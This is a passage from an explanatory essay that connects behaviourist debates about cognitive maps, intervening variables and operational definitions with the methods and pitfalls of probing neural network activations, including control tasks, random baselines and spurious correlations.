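Ritchie tried to rule out learned turns as an explanation in an experiment published in 1948. He trained rats to cross the table and turn towards food on one side, with lights above both the food arm and the matching arm opposite. He then tested them from the opposite side of the table, so a rat that had learned to turn left now had to turn right to reach the food.

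Of the 50 rats, 42 chose a path, and none of the standard explanations predicted their choices. Few took the direct path to the food, but 24 of the 42 took the outermost path on the side of the room where the food had been. They had therefore learned something other than a turn, though it wasn't precise enough to lead them to the food. Tolman distinguished narrow maps, which hold little more than a single route, from comprehensive ones, which allow an animal to find its way from a new starting point. Rats that can find only the correct side of the room fall somewhere between the two.

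Ritchie's doctoral thesis contains a simpler explanation. One wall of the room was brighter than the rest, and when he removed this cue in a preliminary test, the rats showed no preference for any path. The rats in the main experiment had probably steered by the bright wall. This is more flexible than repeating a turn, but it requires no knowledge of how places are related.

Duvelle and Grieves do not think the failure of the sunburst maze refutes the idea of a cognitive map, because later evidence for cognitive maps comes from other tasks and from studies of the brain. Kim mentions a 2020 study in which bats returned home along straight routes they had apparently never flown, although the bats may have used a landmark that the researchers missed.

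### What recordings from the brain added

The hippocampus is a structure deep in the brain that is important for memory. *A Prefrontal-Hippocampal Comparator for Goal-Directed Behavior* credits John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky (1971) with discovering place cells there in freely moving rats. A place cell fires mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, and different cells fire in different parts. A researcher who knows where each cell fires can therefore estimate the rat's location from the cells' activity alone.

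Place cells fire in much the same way in rats blinded early in life as in sighted rats, so they don't simply respond to what a rat sees. The animal's own movement also matters, since the cells nearly stop distinguishing places when an experimenter restrains the rat.

These recordings measured a state inside the animal that varied with its location, which no maze experiment had done. After 1971, researchers could look for the map without waiting for the rat to choose a path. But a place cell might have tracked the rat's location without affecting its behavior, just as the thermometer in the clock-heated room tracked the temperature without affecting the heating.

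Muir and Taube found that rats can fail to take a shortcut even when their brains carry a stable signal of direction. In 2004 they recorded head-direction cells, which fire when an animal faces a particular way, while four rats ran versions of the sunburst maze. Over 16 tests the rats took the shortcut as their first choice only once, and they made an average of 5.5 errors per animal. Yet the cells' preferred directions shifted by less than one degree on average between training and test. These results don't prove that the rats ignored the signal, because an animal can know which way it is facing and still not know, or not care, where to go.

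### What damage to the hippocampus added

Richard Morris and colleagues (1982) tested whether rats need the hippocampus to find a place. They put rats in a tank of cloudy water with a platform hidden below the surface. Nothing marked the platform, so a rat had to learn where it was in relation to the room. This removed the problem of the lamp in the sunburst maze. Rats with damage to the hippocampus had great difficulty finding the hidden platform, but could swim to one they could see.

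The visible platform served as a control, showing that the damaged rats could still swim and still wanted to get out of the water. They had trouble reaching a place that no visible object marked. The experiment therefore showed that a healthy hippocampus matters for this kind of navigation, which recordings alone could not show.

Damaging the area did not show that place cells in particular matter, because damage removes every cell there, whatever its function, and may disturb other areas that depend on the damaged one. The hammer blow to the thermometer is weak evidence for the same reason.

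The timing of the damage can also matter. In Harley's version of the sunburst maze, rats that lost the hippocampus before training spread their choices evenly over the arms, while rats that lost it after training still took the shortcut more often than chance. If taking the shortcut is a sign of a map, this suggests that rats need the hippocampus to learn the layout but not to use what they have learned. However, over 90% of the 126 undamaged rats tested in Harley's maze chose one of the two paths beside the blocked route, and the shortcut was one of those paths, so rats may take it without using a map.

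### What stimulation added

To show causal use, researchers had to activate the cells for one chosen place and see whether the animal behaved as if it were there. Earlier attempts had come close, including one in which experimenters gave sleeping animals a rewarding brain stimulation whenever a certain place cell fired. After waking, the animals visited that cell's place more often, but the reward may also have strengthened other cells active at the same moment.

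Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, activated place cells directly. Each mouse ran along a two-metre virtual track with its head held still. To earn sugar water, the mouse had to wait in a reward zone for three seconds and lick at least three times. It failed the trial if it licked more than ten times outside the zone or ran into the end wall. Before any stimulation, the mice succeeded on 61% of trials.

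The researchers had altered cells in the hippocampus to light up when active and to fire when hit by a laser. In each session, they recorded about 600 cells and identified the place cells among them. They then chose one set, such as those that fired most in the reward zone, and activated it for a second whenever the mouse crossed a point in the middle of the track.

Activating reward-zone cells made the mice lick more in the middle of the track, where there was no reward. On average, only 15 of the chosen cells responded to the laser. Activating cells for the start of the track did not increase licking there, and neither did activating a larger group of cells with no preferred place. The effect therefore depended on which cells fired, and it tended to be larger in sessions where more reward-zone cells responded.

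The results with the start-zone cells make it more likely that these cells represent a place, and less likely that they signal licking or the expectation of sugar. Mice slow down and lick in the reward zone, so cells that are active there could carry any of these signals. But when the researchers activated start-zone cells in the middle of the track, the mice ran past the reward zone more often than when the researchers activated reward-zone cells, and they licked less in the zone on the trials when they overshot. A signal for licking would not explain why the mice behaved as though they were further back along the track than they were, but a mistaken sense of position would.

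In this experiment, the laser probably activated some unintended cells above or below the imaged layer. Stimulating place cells also suppressed other place cells, and many cells had changed their preferred locations by the end of the session. The behaviour may therefore have depended on a wider disturbance that the chosen cells set off. On later trials, the mice began to slow down before reaching the point where the laser came on, which suggests that they had come to expect it.

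Even so, Robinson and colleagues came much closer to showing causal use than anyone could with recordings or damage. They changed a state they had identified by its apparent content, and the animals' behaviour changed in the direction expected from that content. They did not show that the mice had a map in Tolman's full sense. A mouse on a straight track needs to know how far along it is, but it never has to work out a new route between two places. The cells could therefore represent the mouse's current position even if the mouse had no wider map.

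### A signal that the decision did not need

Brain researchers have good reason to insist on interventions. In the moving-dot experiments described earlier, the monkey reports its judgement by looking at one of two targets. As the evidence builds up, many cells in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of the brain become steadily more active before the monkey looks towards the target they respond to most. The activity of these cells can be used to predict the monkey's answer, and many researchers took LIP to be a place where the decision is made.

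Katz and colleagues (2016) recorded decision signals in LIP and then temporarily silenced the area with a drug. The monkeys' decisions remained largely intact, whereas silencing the motion area MT made their judgements much worse. The activity in LIP may have reflected a decision that other areas were making. Language models also contain signals that researchers can read but the model doesn't need for the task.

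*Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* describes a similar result for judgements of number. However, LIP can be important in one task even if a signal it carries has no effect in another. The same paper cites evidence that silencing LIP slows monkeys when they search a display for a target. When a monkey is free to look at either of two targets, silencing LIP also affects which one it chooses, according to earlier work that Christopoulos, Kagan and Andersen (2018) discuss in *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions*.

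An unchanged decision also doesn't prove that LIP normally does nothing, because other areas may take over its function. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* reports experiments on four monkeys. Two judged moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. Silencing the parietal cortex, the region that includes LIP, impaired their decisions, but the monkeys compensated on two time scales. Averaging over a whole session could hide such a deficit, so the decisions made soon after the silencing begins are especially informative.

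## Is an operationally defined state real, or a summary of the data?

Psychologists in the 1940s argued about whether a term such as a rat's "demand" for food named something in the rat or only summarised observations. Tolman linked demand to the hours since the rat last ate and the turns it then made, but nobody could point to the demand itself, as brain researchers can point to a place cell they record from or a patch of cortex they silence, even when they dispute its role. In 1948, MacCorquodale and Meehl replied that psychologists were using two kinds of concept and that the answer was different for each.

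### Resistance and the electron

Their examples come from electricity. If a wire has a resistance of 6 ohms, 12 volts will drive a current of 2 amperes through it, 24 volts will drive 4 amperes, and so on. Someone who accepts all these facts about volts and amperes can't sensibly doubt that the wire has that resistance. Physicists also believe in electrons because of instrument readings, but by "electron" they mean a particle, with a mass and a charge, that would exist even if nobody had built the instruments. They could therefore be wrong that the particle exists even if every reading is correct.

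MacCorquodale and Meehl proposed keeping Tolman's phrase "intervening variable" for concepts like resistance, and calling concepts like the electron "hypothetical constructs". A statement about an intervening variable is true if the laws relating the observations hold and false if they fail. A statement about a hypothetical construct is also false if the laws fail, but it can be false even when they hold, because it has what the philosopher Hans Reichenbach called "surplus meaning".

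They used Boyle's law to show where the surplus comes from. The law states that the pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume stays constant at a fixed temperature. A physicist can derive it by assuming that the gas consists of tiny particles that obey the laws of mechanics and bounce off the walls. The derivation includes the mass and speed of a particle, which the physicist doesn't measure. But measurements of pressure and volume don't imply that the particles exist. Repeatedly confirming Boyle's law therefore confirms one consequence of the particle theory, and the theory may still be wrong.

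Theorists can shift from one kind of concept to the other without noticing. Hull measured inhibition by how much of an animal's readiness to respond it cancels, which makes it an intervening variable. But in the accompanying text he wrote about an inhibitory substance that the bloodstream removes. A physiologist could search for that substance and find nothing, even if all of Hull's predictions about behaviour came true. MacCorquodale and Meehl were harsher about Freud's libido. Freud introduced the term as a general name for sexual needs, but soon described libido as flowing, getting dammed up and returning to its earlier channels, although the nervous system has no such channels. MacCorquodale and Meehl didn't object to unobservable things, but they wanted theorists to introduce them openly and check that they were compatible with existing knowledge in neighbouring sciences.

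### Fifteen versions of one equation

Hull's equation for habit strength involves a lot of arbitrary choice. It multiplies a maximum, M, by four factors, one for each condition the experimenter controls. If M is 100 and the factors are 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.75, the habit strength is 27.

Another psychologist could leave the whole product unnamed and name only the last factor, the one for rewarded trials, which MacCorquodale and Meehl call "cumulative reinforcement". Multiplying M by the other three factors gives 36, the level that the whole product approaches with practice under these conditions, and 36 × 0.75 is again 27. A third psychologist could set aside the factor for the time between stimulus and response, get 30 from the rest, and divide by a new variable equal to 1 ÷ 0.9. The result is still 27, and the three psychologists will also make the same predictions for every other experiment.

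MacCorquodale and Meehl count 15 equivalent sets of intervening variables, one for each way of sorting four factors into groups: one with all four together, seven with two groups, six with three, and one with each factor on its own. No experiment on responses can distinguish between these sets, because they all multiply out to the same function of the same four conditions.

MacCorquodale and Meehl thought it plausible that habit strength is a real state of the animal, whereas the third psychologist's divisor is only a piece of algebra. But they pointed out that this view needs a claim the equation doesn't contain, that rewarded practice leaves some lasting change in the animal. A theorist could invent a similar claim for the divisor, such as a trace that fades in the animal's nerve circuits. Without such an addition, habit strength "exists" only in the trivial sense that the law holds, so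 anyone who accepts Hull's curves may find habit strength inconvenient but can't reject it as false.

### Could psychologists do without the middle term?

In *Recent Issues. Chapter 10*, Skinner recalls that he had used the name "third variables" for the conditions, besides the stimulus, on which the strength of a reflex depends. Tolman called them "intervening". Skinner suspected that this was where his approach diverged from what became cognitive psychology. The experimenter controls a third variable such as hours without water, whereas an intervening variable sounds like something in the animal.

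In 1953, Skinner set out his objection as a chain with three links: an experimenter withholds water, the animal becomes thirsty, and it drinks. If the time without water determines the thirst, and the thirst determines the drinking, then the time without water determines the drinking, and an experimenter who knows it can predict the drinking without mentioning thirst. If the experimenter doesn't know it, they have to infer the thirst from the drinking, and can't then use the thirst to explain the drinking.

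MacCorquodale and Meehl had already conceded most of this, since they held that only convenience could justify an intervening variable. They also saw an advantage in Skinner's position, because he assumed nothing about events inside the animal and so no discovery about the nervous system could contradict him. He did use a few summarising terms, including a "reflex reserve", which he defined as the total number of responses an animal would still give without further training. When he wrote of a "strain on the reserve", MacCorquodale and Meehl found it hard to tell whether he was still only summarising data.

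### Nine links or six

Neal Miller, a psychologist at Yale, answered in 1959 that thirst has more than one cause and more than one effect. Experimenters can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting it with a salt solution. They can then measure how much water it drinks, how fast it presses a bar to get water, or how much bitter quinine they must add to the water before the rat stops drinking. An experimenter who follows Skinner and relates each treatment directly to each measure must establish nine links. If all the treatments act through a single state of thirst, there are only six links, three from the treatments to thirst and three from thirst to the measures.

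Connecting m treatments directly to n measures takes m × n links, while connecting them through thirst takes m + n. With one of each, thirst turns one link into two, so Skinner was right about his own example. With two of each, there are four links either way. With ten of each, there are 100 direct links but only 20 through thirst.

The economy depends on an assumption that could be false. Suppose experimenters find a period without water, an amount of dry food and a dose of salt that each make rats drink 10 millilitres. If rats drink more whenever they are thirstier, the three groups must be equally thirsty, so they should press the bar at the same rate and tolerate the same amount of quinine. In this invented example, the rats that went without water press 12 times a minute.

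| Treatment | Water drunk | Presses a minute, if there is one thirst | Presses a minute, in a result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No water for a day | 10 ml | 12 | 12 |
| Dry food | 10 ml | 12 | 12 |
| Salt injection | 10 ml | 12 | 5 |

A single level of thirst can't produce both 12 presses and 5. The experimenters would first have to check that the injection hadn't made the rats ill or stiff. If it hadn't, they would have to split thirst into at least two variables or go back to direct links. MacCorquodale and Meehl made the same point about electric current, which physicists can measure by the silver it deposits or how far it deflects a needle. The two methods give the same result, but no definition guarantees this.

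If each measure rises in proportion to the size of each treatment, the direct account has nine slopes, each of which can take any value. The account with one thirst has three numbers for how much thirst a unit of each treatment produces and three for how much of each behaviour a unit of thirst produces. One of these six only sets the unit of thirst, because doubling the first three and halving the others changes no prediction. That leaves five free numbers to fit nine slopes, so assuming a single thirst puts four independent constraints on the slopes, any of which the data could violate. For example, if an hour without water adds twice as many millilitres of drinking as it adds presses a minute, then a gram of dry food must do so too.

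The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to weigh this kind of simplicity against a closer fit, which Sober, in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, applies to hypotheses about animals. To estimate how well a model will predict new data, a researcher sets its free numbers to the values that best fit the old data, takes the logarithm of the probability that it then gives those data, and subtracts the number of free numbers:

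score = log(probability of the data at the best fit) − number of free numbers

The direct account loses nine points and the account with one thirst variable loses five. The nine slopes will always fit the old data at least as well, but the direct account scores higher only if its log-likelihood is greater by more than four, which means it must make the data more than about 55 times as probable as the other account does. Otherwise the experimenter should expect the single variable to predict better, because some of the extra slopes will have fitted chance variation in the first batch of rats.

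So the middle term can be useful for prediction, but Sober's explanation of why gives realists little support. Under Akaike's rule, researchers can sometimes expect a model they know to be false to predict better than one they know to be true. A good score is therefore a reason to use thirst in predictions, but a much weaker reason to believe in it. Skinner's followers can even accept the pattern in the table and state it without mentioning thirst, by saying that whenever two treatments lead to equal drinking, they lead to equal bar pressing. They would still have to explain why such different treatments follow this pattern. The obvious explanation is that the treatments have a common effect inside the rat.

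Experimenters can also compare rats that have all had the same treatment. If drinking and bar pressing both depend on a thirst that varies from rat to rat, the rats that drink more should also press faster, but not necessarily if the treatment affects the two responses by separate routes. An abstract on the site Behaviorist Book Club reports Sober's argument that data on two or more responses together could refute the radical behaviourist claim that environmental conditions alone account for learned behaviour. A behaviourist could reply that the rats also differ in size and past training, which might affect both responses. Experimenters would have to rule out that explanation before attributing the correlation to thirst.

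Miller knew from his own work that different measures of hunger can give conflicting results. When he damaged one part of the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, his rats ate until they were grossly obese but did not show the other signs of hunger. A psychologist who defined hunger by the amount eaten would have concluded that the damage made the rats hungrier.

Tolman had met a similar puzzle when, as Green describes, he measured demand for food by counting how often a rat would cross an electrified grid to reach it. The number of crossings rose over the first 48 hours without food, stayed about the same up to 96 hours, and then fell. If crossings measured hunger directly, a starving rat would stop getting hungrier after two days and become less hungry after four. Green thinks it obvious that the rat had reached the limit of its running and then grew weak. He is surely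 right, but his explanation requires hunger to be something other than the number of crossings. Rats with equal scores at 48 and 96 hours could differ in hunger, so any test that matches groups on one measure has to check for such a ceiling.

### What did Tolman think he was describing?

MacCorquodale and Meehl classed Tolman's demand as a pure intervening variable and thought his system almost free of hypothetical constructs. They found one lapse, where he borrowed Hull's diagram of small internal responses as an example. The diagram referred to events in nerves and muscles that either occur or don't.

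Amundson thinks this standard reading makes Tolman an oddity for combining cognition with operationism. Psychologists who explain behaviour by cognition have mostly been realists about it, while operationists have mostly preferred stimulus and response. After studying Tolman's philosophical background and his writings on method, Amundson concluded that he "was a cognitivist and a realist", and so fit the usual pattern. Green gives some support for this from Tolman's 1932 book, which describes "behavior-adjustments", organic events that change what the animal does next. These events are hard to define by behaviour because they stand in for actual behaviour.

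Delmore answers mainly from Tolman's later writing. In 1959, Tolman described his variables as an aid to thinking and added that people see only the conditions and the behaviour. He hardly mentioned cognitive maps in the 12 years after his lecture on them. When he drew one in 1949, it showed a person rather than a maze. Punishment keeps the person from sexual activity, and the person turns the resulting aggression on outsiders to win social approval. Delmore concludes that Tolman's map was the psychologist's diagram of the causes of behaviour, not something the rat has.

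This fits the 1949 drawing well but the lecture badly. Tolman told his audience that "something like a field map of the environment gets established in the rat's brain". Delmore takes this as a loose metaphor from a popular talk. That is possible, but even a loose metaphor about the rat's brain would describe something in the rat, not a psychologist's diagram. In the 1959 chapter, Tolman also admitted that his intervening variables came mainly from his own experience of having a mind, and that his colleague Wolfgang Köhler was probably right to call him a "cryptophenomenologist". This explains where he got his ideas but doesn't settle whether he thought rats had anything to match them.

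Tolman may have been a realist when he lectured and more cautious when he wrote about method. Whether he was a realist matters little for demand, because its definition leads to the same predictions either way. It matters more for maps, because a map can be distorted or incomplete, and people can ask where in the animal it is. Delmore notes that MacCorquodale and Meehl worried in 1954 that readers would give Tolman's maps the properties of ordinary ones. O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel did so deliberately in 1978, when they proposed that the map was in the brain and remarked that Tolman's did not seem to be. Whatever Tolman had meant, "cognitive map" was by then the name of a hypothetical construct, and physiologists could find out that the proposal was wrong.

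### Why psychologists gave up the strict rule

Russell's objection to Bridgman applies equally to Miller's three measures of thirst, which the strict rule would treat as three concepts. Green points out that the same problem arises even with one kind of instrument. Two rulers would define two lengths, as would two people using one ruler, or one person using it on Monday and again on Tuesday. The rule would also prevent anyone from calling a digital watch better than a spring-driven one, since "better" implies that both watches measure the same time.

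Psychologists who called themselves operationists disagreed about whether two different operations can define the same construct. In 1945 the *Psychological Review* put the question to six contributors. Harold Israel, a critic of the movement, answered that they never can. Bridgman thought it was never safe to assume that they do. Boring and the philosopher Herbert Feigl would allow it once experiments had established that the operations were equivalent, and Skinner would allow it if both led to the same response. Carroll Pratt did not address the question. Boring's answer is sensible, but it requires abandoning Bridgman's rule, because experiments can't show that two operations measure the same thing if each operation defines a separate thing.

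The logical positivists at first welcomed Bridgman's ideas, but they later raised another objection, that the meaning of a scientific term should start out incomplete. If hunger simply is hours without food, a psychologist can learn nothing more about it than how many hours have passed. Carl Hempel called this necessary incompleteness "openness of meaning".

Even Hull did not meet his own standard. *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule* notes that he never built the relation between drive and hours of deprivation into his 1943 theory. He wrote that drive was some function of the hours and left later experimenters to find out which function. Reviewing the theory in 1954, Sigmund Koch concluded that Hull had failed to establish the explicit links between conditions, variables and behaviour that he demanded of others. Textbooks were slower to change. Around 1990, Green took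 some 20 research methods books from library shelves and found that 19 treated operational definitions as central to good science, and that 17 of those paid little or no attention to the objections.

### Converging operations

In 1956, Wendell Garner, Harold Hake and Charles Eriksen argued that an experimenter should instead establish a concept with two or more procedures that rule out different explanations of the same result. They called these procedures converging operations.

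Psychologists at the time disagreed about why people needed a longer look at a rude word flashed on a screen before they could report it. People might have been slow to see the word, or they might have seen it at once and been reluctant to say it aloud. Defining perception as whatever the viewer reports removes this distinction. But an experimenter can test it by teaching people to say "table" when they see the rude word, and the reverse. If people still need a longer look when the rude word is on the screen, the difficulty is in seeing it, but if they need a longer look when they have to say the rude word, the difficulty is in saying it.

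The second procedure helps because it doesn't share the weakness of the first. If you measure a desk with two rulers from the same misprinted batch, both will give the same wrong length. In Miller's example, an illness that left rats too weak to press a bar might not stop them from drinking from a dish, so using both measures can expose an error that would go unnoticed with only one.

### Construct validity

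Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, developed a similar idea for tests of personality and ability, which often have no accepted standard to be checked against. They ask what evidence would justify treating a score as a measure of an attribute that no single procedure defines. One of their examples is a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure academic ambition or proneness to anxiety.

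Cronbach and Meehl then imagine further results. Scores correlate at 0.45 with how tense a student's friends think he is, at 0.55 with how much painful shocks disrupt his thinking, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. The scores barely correlate with social class or career plans. Ambition would explain the sweating, but it gives no reason to expect the result with shocks, and one would expect ambitious students to have distinctive career plans. Anxiety would explain all the results, so Cronbach and Meehl would accept that interpretation with substantial confidence, though they would not call it proved.

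They also describe a failed measure of empathy. Many researchers had defined empathy operationally as a judge's ability to predict how someone would answer a questionnaire after watching that person briefly. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depend on several features of how the judge sees people in general. For instance, a judge who assumes that everybody is like himself will do well whenever he meets someone similar. The scores therefore can't show that he has perceived anything about that particular person. A strict operationist would have to reply that empathy is whatever the procedure measures.

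On this view, a concept gets its meaning from all the laws in which it occurs, which Cronbach and Meehl call its "nomological network". Some of those laws must involve observable things, but the concept needn't reduce to any of those things. If hunger is the body's need for food, for example, hours since feeding can't define it, because a rat that has been running all day has used more energy than one that has slept. Bridgman thought surveyors and astronomers could use the word "length" in the same sense only where both of their methods could be applied. On the network view, a shared theory can justify using the same word even where the methods don't overlap. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a flask, although no instrument can measure both, because the same theory of heat covers the two.

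When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment. Cronbach and Meehl let researchers revise whichever they trust least. To keep researchers from explaining every failure away, they require a revised test or theory to pass on fresh data before anyone relies on it, and they hold that a claim can't survive repeated failures. Green admires the effort but doubts that it rescued operationism, and he agrees with critics that its assumptions about how words relate to things are out of date. Psychologists can follow Cronbach and Meehl's rules without accepting those assumptions.

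Feest's view of operational definitions as tools for exploration suits this way of working. An experimenter who begins by treating hours without food as hunger has a way to produce the state and something to compare with the eating, bar-pressing and quinine measures. If the measures disagree, the experimenter can change the definition. Even Green grants that operational definitions may help in "piloting nascent thought". Cronbach and Meehl give temperature as an example of such a change. People first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the sense of touch. But thermometers gave steadier results, such as nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material, and people now trust them over touch.

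## What does a successful probe show?

A researcher can turn "this network represents the board" into an operational claim by training a probe and reporting its accuracy. This method has the same weakness as measuring a rat's hunger by how often it crosses an electrified grid. Each score depends on the state of interest, but also on the instrument and on anything else that varies with that state.

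### Fitting a probe

Here x is an input, h(x) is the activations the network computes from it at some layer, and z is the property of interest, such as whether a square holds a black piece. The researcher collects pairs of h(x) and z and uses some of them to adjust the probe's parameters until it gives high probability to the correct values of z. The researcher then tests the probe on the remaining pairs, because a probe with enough parameters could get the training pairs right by memorising them.

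For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

score = w · h(x) + b

probability of "yes" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

Here w · h(x) is the weighted sum of the activations. In an invented case with two activations, 2 and −1, weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and b = −1, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability of "yes" is about 0.82. If there are more than two labels, the probe computes a score for each one:

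probabilities = softmax(A h(x) + b)

A has one row of weights per label, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. A multilayer probe adds a hidden layer, giving softmax(W₂ g(W₁ h(x))), where g replaces negative numbers with zero.

The extra stage matters because it can compute something the network never did. Suppose two activations, h₁ and h₂, are each 0 or 1, and z is "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. No linear probe can get this right. The scores for (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1), but the first total has to be positive and the second negative. A multilayer probe can compute g(h₁ − h₂) + g(h₂ − h₁), which is 1 when the activations differ and 0 when they match. But the probe is then making the comparison, and the network may have stored two separate facts without ever comparing them.

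### Processing cannot add information

Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. For example, the moves so far in a board game determine the position, so a probe that had learned the rules could work out the board from activations that merely copied the list of moves.

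Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, put this in terms of mutual information, which measures how much uncertainty about z disappears once h is known:

I(z; h) = H(z) − H(z | h)

H(z) is the uncertainty about z beforehand and H(z | h) is what remains. If a square is black or white equally often, H(z) is 1 bit. Because the network calculates h(x) from x and nothing else, a theorem called the data-processing inequality applies:

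I(z; h(x)) ≤ I(z; x)

So the activations can't contain more information about z than the input did. Pimentel and colleagues argue that they contain exactly as much if every sentence produces different activations, as is almost certain, because someone could then in principle recover the sentence from the activations. A perfect probe would then get the same score at every layer, and we could learn about language from that score but nothing about the network.

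They draw a surprising conclusion about which probe to use. A probe's average error on new data, measured in bits, gives a lower limit on the information present:

I(z; h) ≥ H(z) − error

If a weak probe leaves an error of 0.6 bits about the square, the activations hold at least 0.4 bits. If a stronger probe brings the error down to 0.1, they hold at least 0.9. Anyone who wants to know how much information is there should therefore use the best probe available, however complicated. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes how Zhu and Rudzicz connected the two views in 2020, by splitting the error into parts:

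error = H(z) − I(z; h) + the probe's own shortfall

A low error therefore needs both informative activations and a probe good enough to exploit them.

In practice, results depend heavily on that shortfall. Pimentel and colleagues trained probes to identify parts of speech in 11 languages, using either the language model BERT or fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers whatever the sentence. The estimate for BERT was higher in only five languages, and in Turkish it was clearly lower. In theory it can't be lower, because the word itself can be recovered from BERT's activations. The information in fastText must have been easier for the probes to learn from a limited number of examples.

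Pimentel and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract the property. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer one way to measure this: the length of the message needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that predicts the labels well shortens the message, but the message must also describe the probe, which takes more space if the probe is complicated. The total length thus reflects both the probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it.

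Many researchers use a linear probe as a stand-in for later layers. In *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) call this a reasonable proxy in many cases, but point out that most steps between layers of a language network are nonlinear. A later layer may be able to use information that a linear probe misses.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang proposed testing how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that sort each word into one of 45 parts of speech. They also built a control task, which gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. If "dog" gets the tag for past-tense verbs, every "dog" in the training and test sentences has that tag. A probe can do well on this task only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the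 probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of only 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The multilayer probes did only 0.1 points better than the linear one on real tags, but over 20 points better on random ones. When a probe has low selectivity, its accuracy can't rule out that it succeeded by memorising, though low selectivity doesn't prove that it did. The last two rows show that researchers can shrink a probe, and with it much of its capacity to memorise, while losing almost no accuracy on the real task.

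Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second layer gave higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps any probe that works by memorising them.

Pimentel and colleagues object that the best solution to the control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing a language involves memorising many words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a different problem with a method that gets the tags by prompting the language model itself. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones, so it looked unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested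 the opposite. Its success on random tags may have depended on information in the model's activations, whereas Hewitt and Liang had assumed that only the probe could learn such tags. Selectivity is therefore useful for detecting an overpowered probe but is a poor measure of how much a network represents.

Researchers still use this idea despite these objections, and they adapt it to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on states taken from a model's written reasoning to predict which of them will lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Early states work more often, so a probe could do well just by telling early states from late ones. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All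 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other. AUROC, also called AUC, is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

Completely shuffling the labels is a much weaker test. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes that sort cases into three classes have accuracies between 0.69 and 0.91, which fall to an average of 0.332 after shuffling. Even the most powerful probe would get only about one in three right after such a shuffle, because no rule carries over to new cases. The test can expose a faulty experiment, such as one in which test cases have leaked into the training set, but it can't show that a probe is too powerful. This is why Hewitt and Liang gave each word a fixed random tag.

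### Untrained networks

A probe can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe on the activations of a BERT model with random weights instead of trained ones could tell positive film reviews from negative ones with better than trivial accuracy. The title refers to an experiment with a similar result. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and, using standard methods of the time, found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions shown.

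A probe can succeed on a random network because the network scrambles its input without destroying the information in it. If the word "awful" leaves a recognisable trace in the activations, a probe can learn that reviews with this trace are usually negative. To attribute a probe's success to training, a researcher has to show that the probe does better on the trained network than on an untrained one with the same design. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* finds that this comparison eliminates some apparent discoveries and makes others much smaller. It also recommends narrower comparisons, such as randomising a single block of the network or using a partly trained copy.

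### Accidental correlations

Even a probe that does much better on the trained network may be detecting something that merely accompanies the property. For example, a probe for dangerous requests might respond to the word "kill", which can be checked by including harmless questions about how to kill a computer process.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests probes on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests in which many of the safe ones sound dangerous. The probes reached AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931 in four families of models, while the best classifier using only the words reached 0.728. On OR-Bench, which other people wrote by a different method, the same probes reached only 0.669 to 0.840 and the word classifier 0.640, so the probes' advantage nearly disappeared in one family. Part of what the probes had learned was therefore specific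 to how XSTest was written.

*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a similar drop for probes that grade the writing of language learners. The probes beat a baseline by an average of 0.141 on familiar collections of texts but by only 0.043 on new ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper suggests that the probes had learned to recognise languages and topics that went with high or low grades.

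Some studies now include this check in their design. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares its probes for authorship with classifiers that use short runs of letters, short runs of words, or 14 simple statistics such as sentence length. Its fourth baseline is a probe on the numbers that represent the words before the network processes them. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model's training data included certain test questions, requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that can be built from superficial differences between the two sets of questions.

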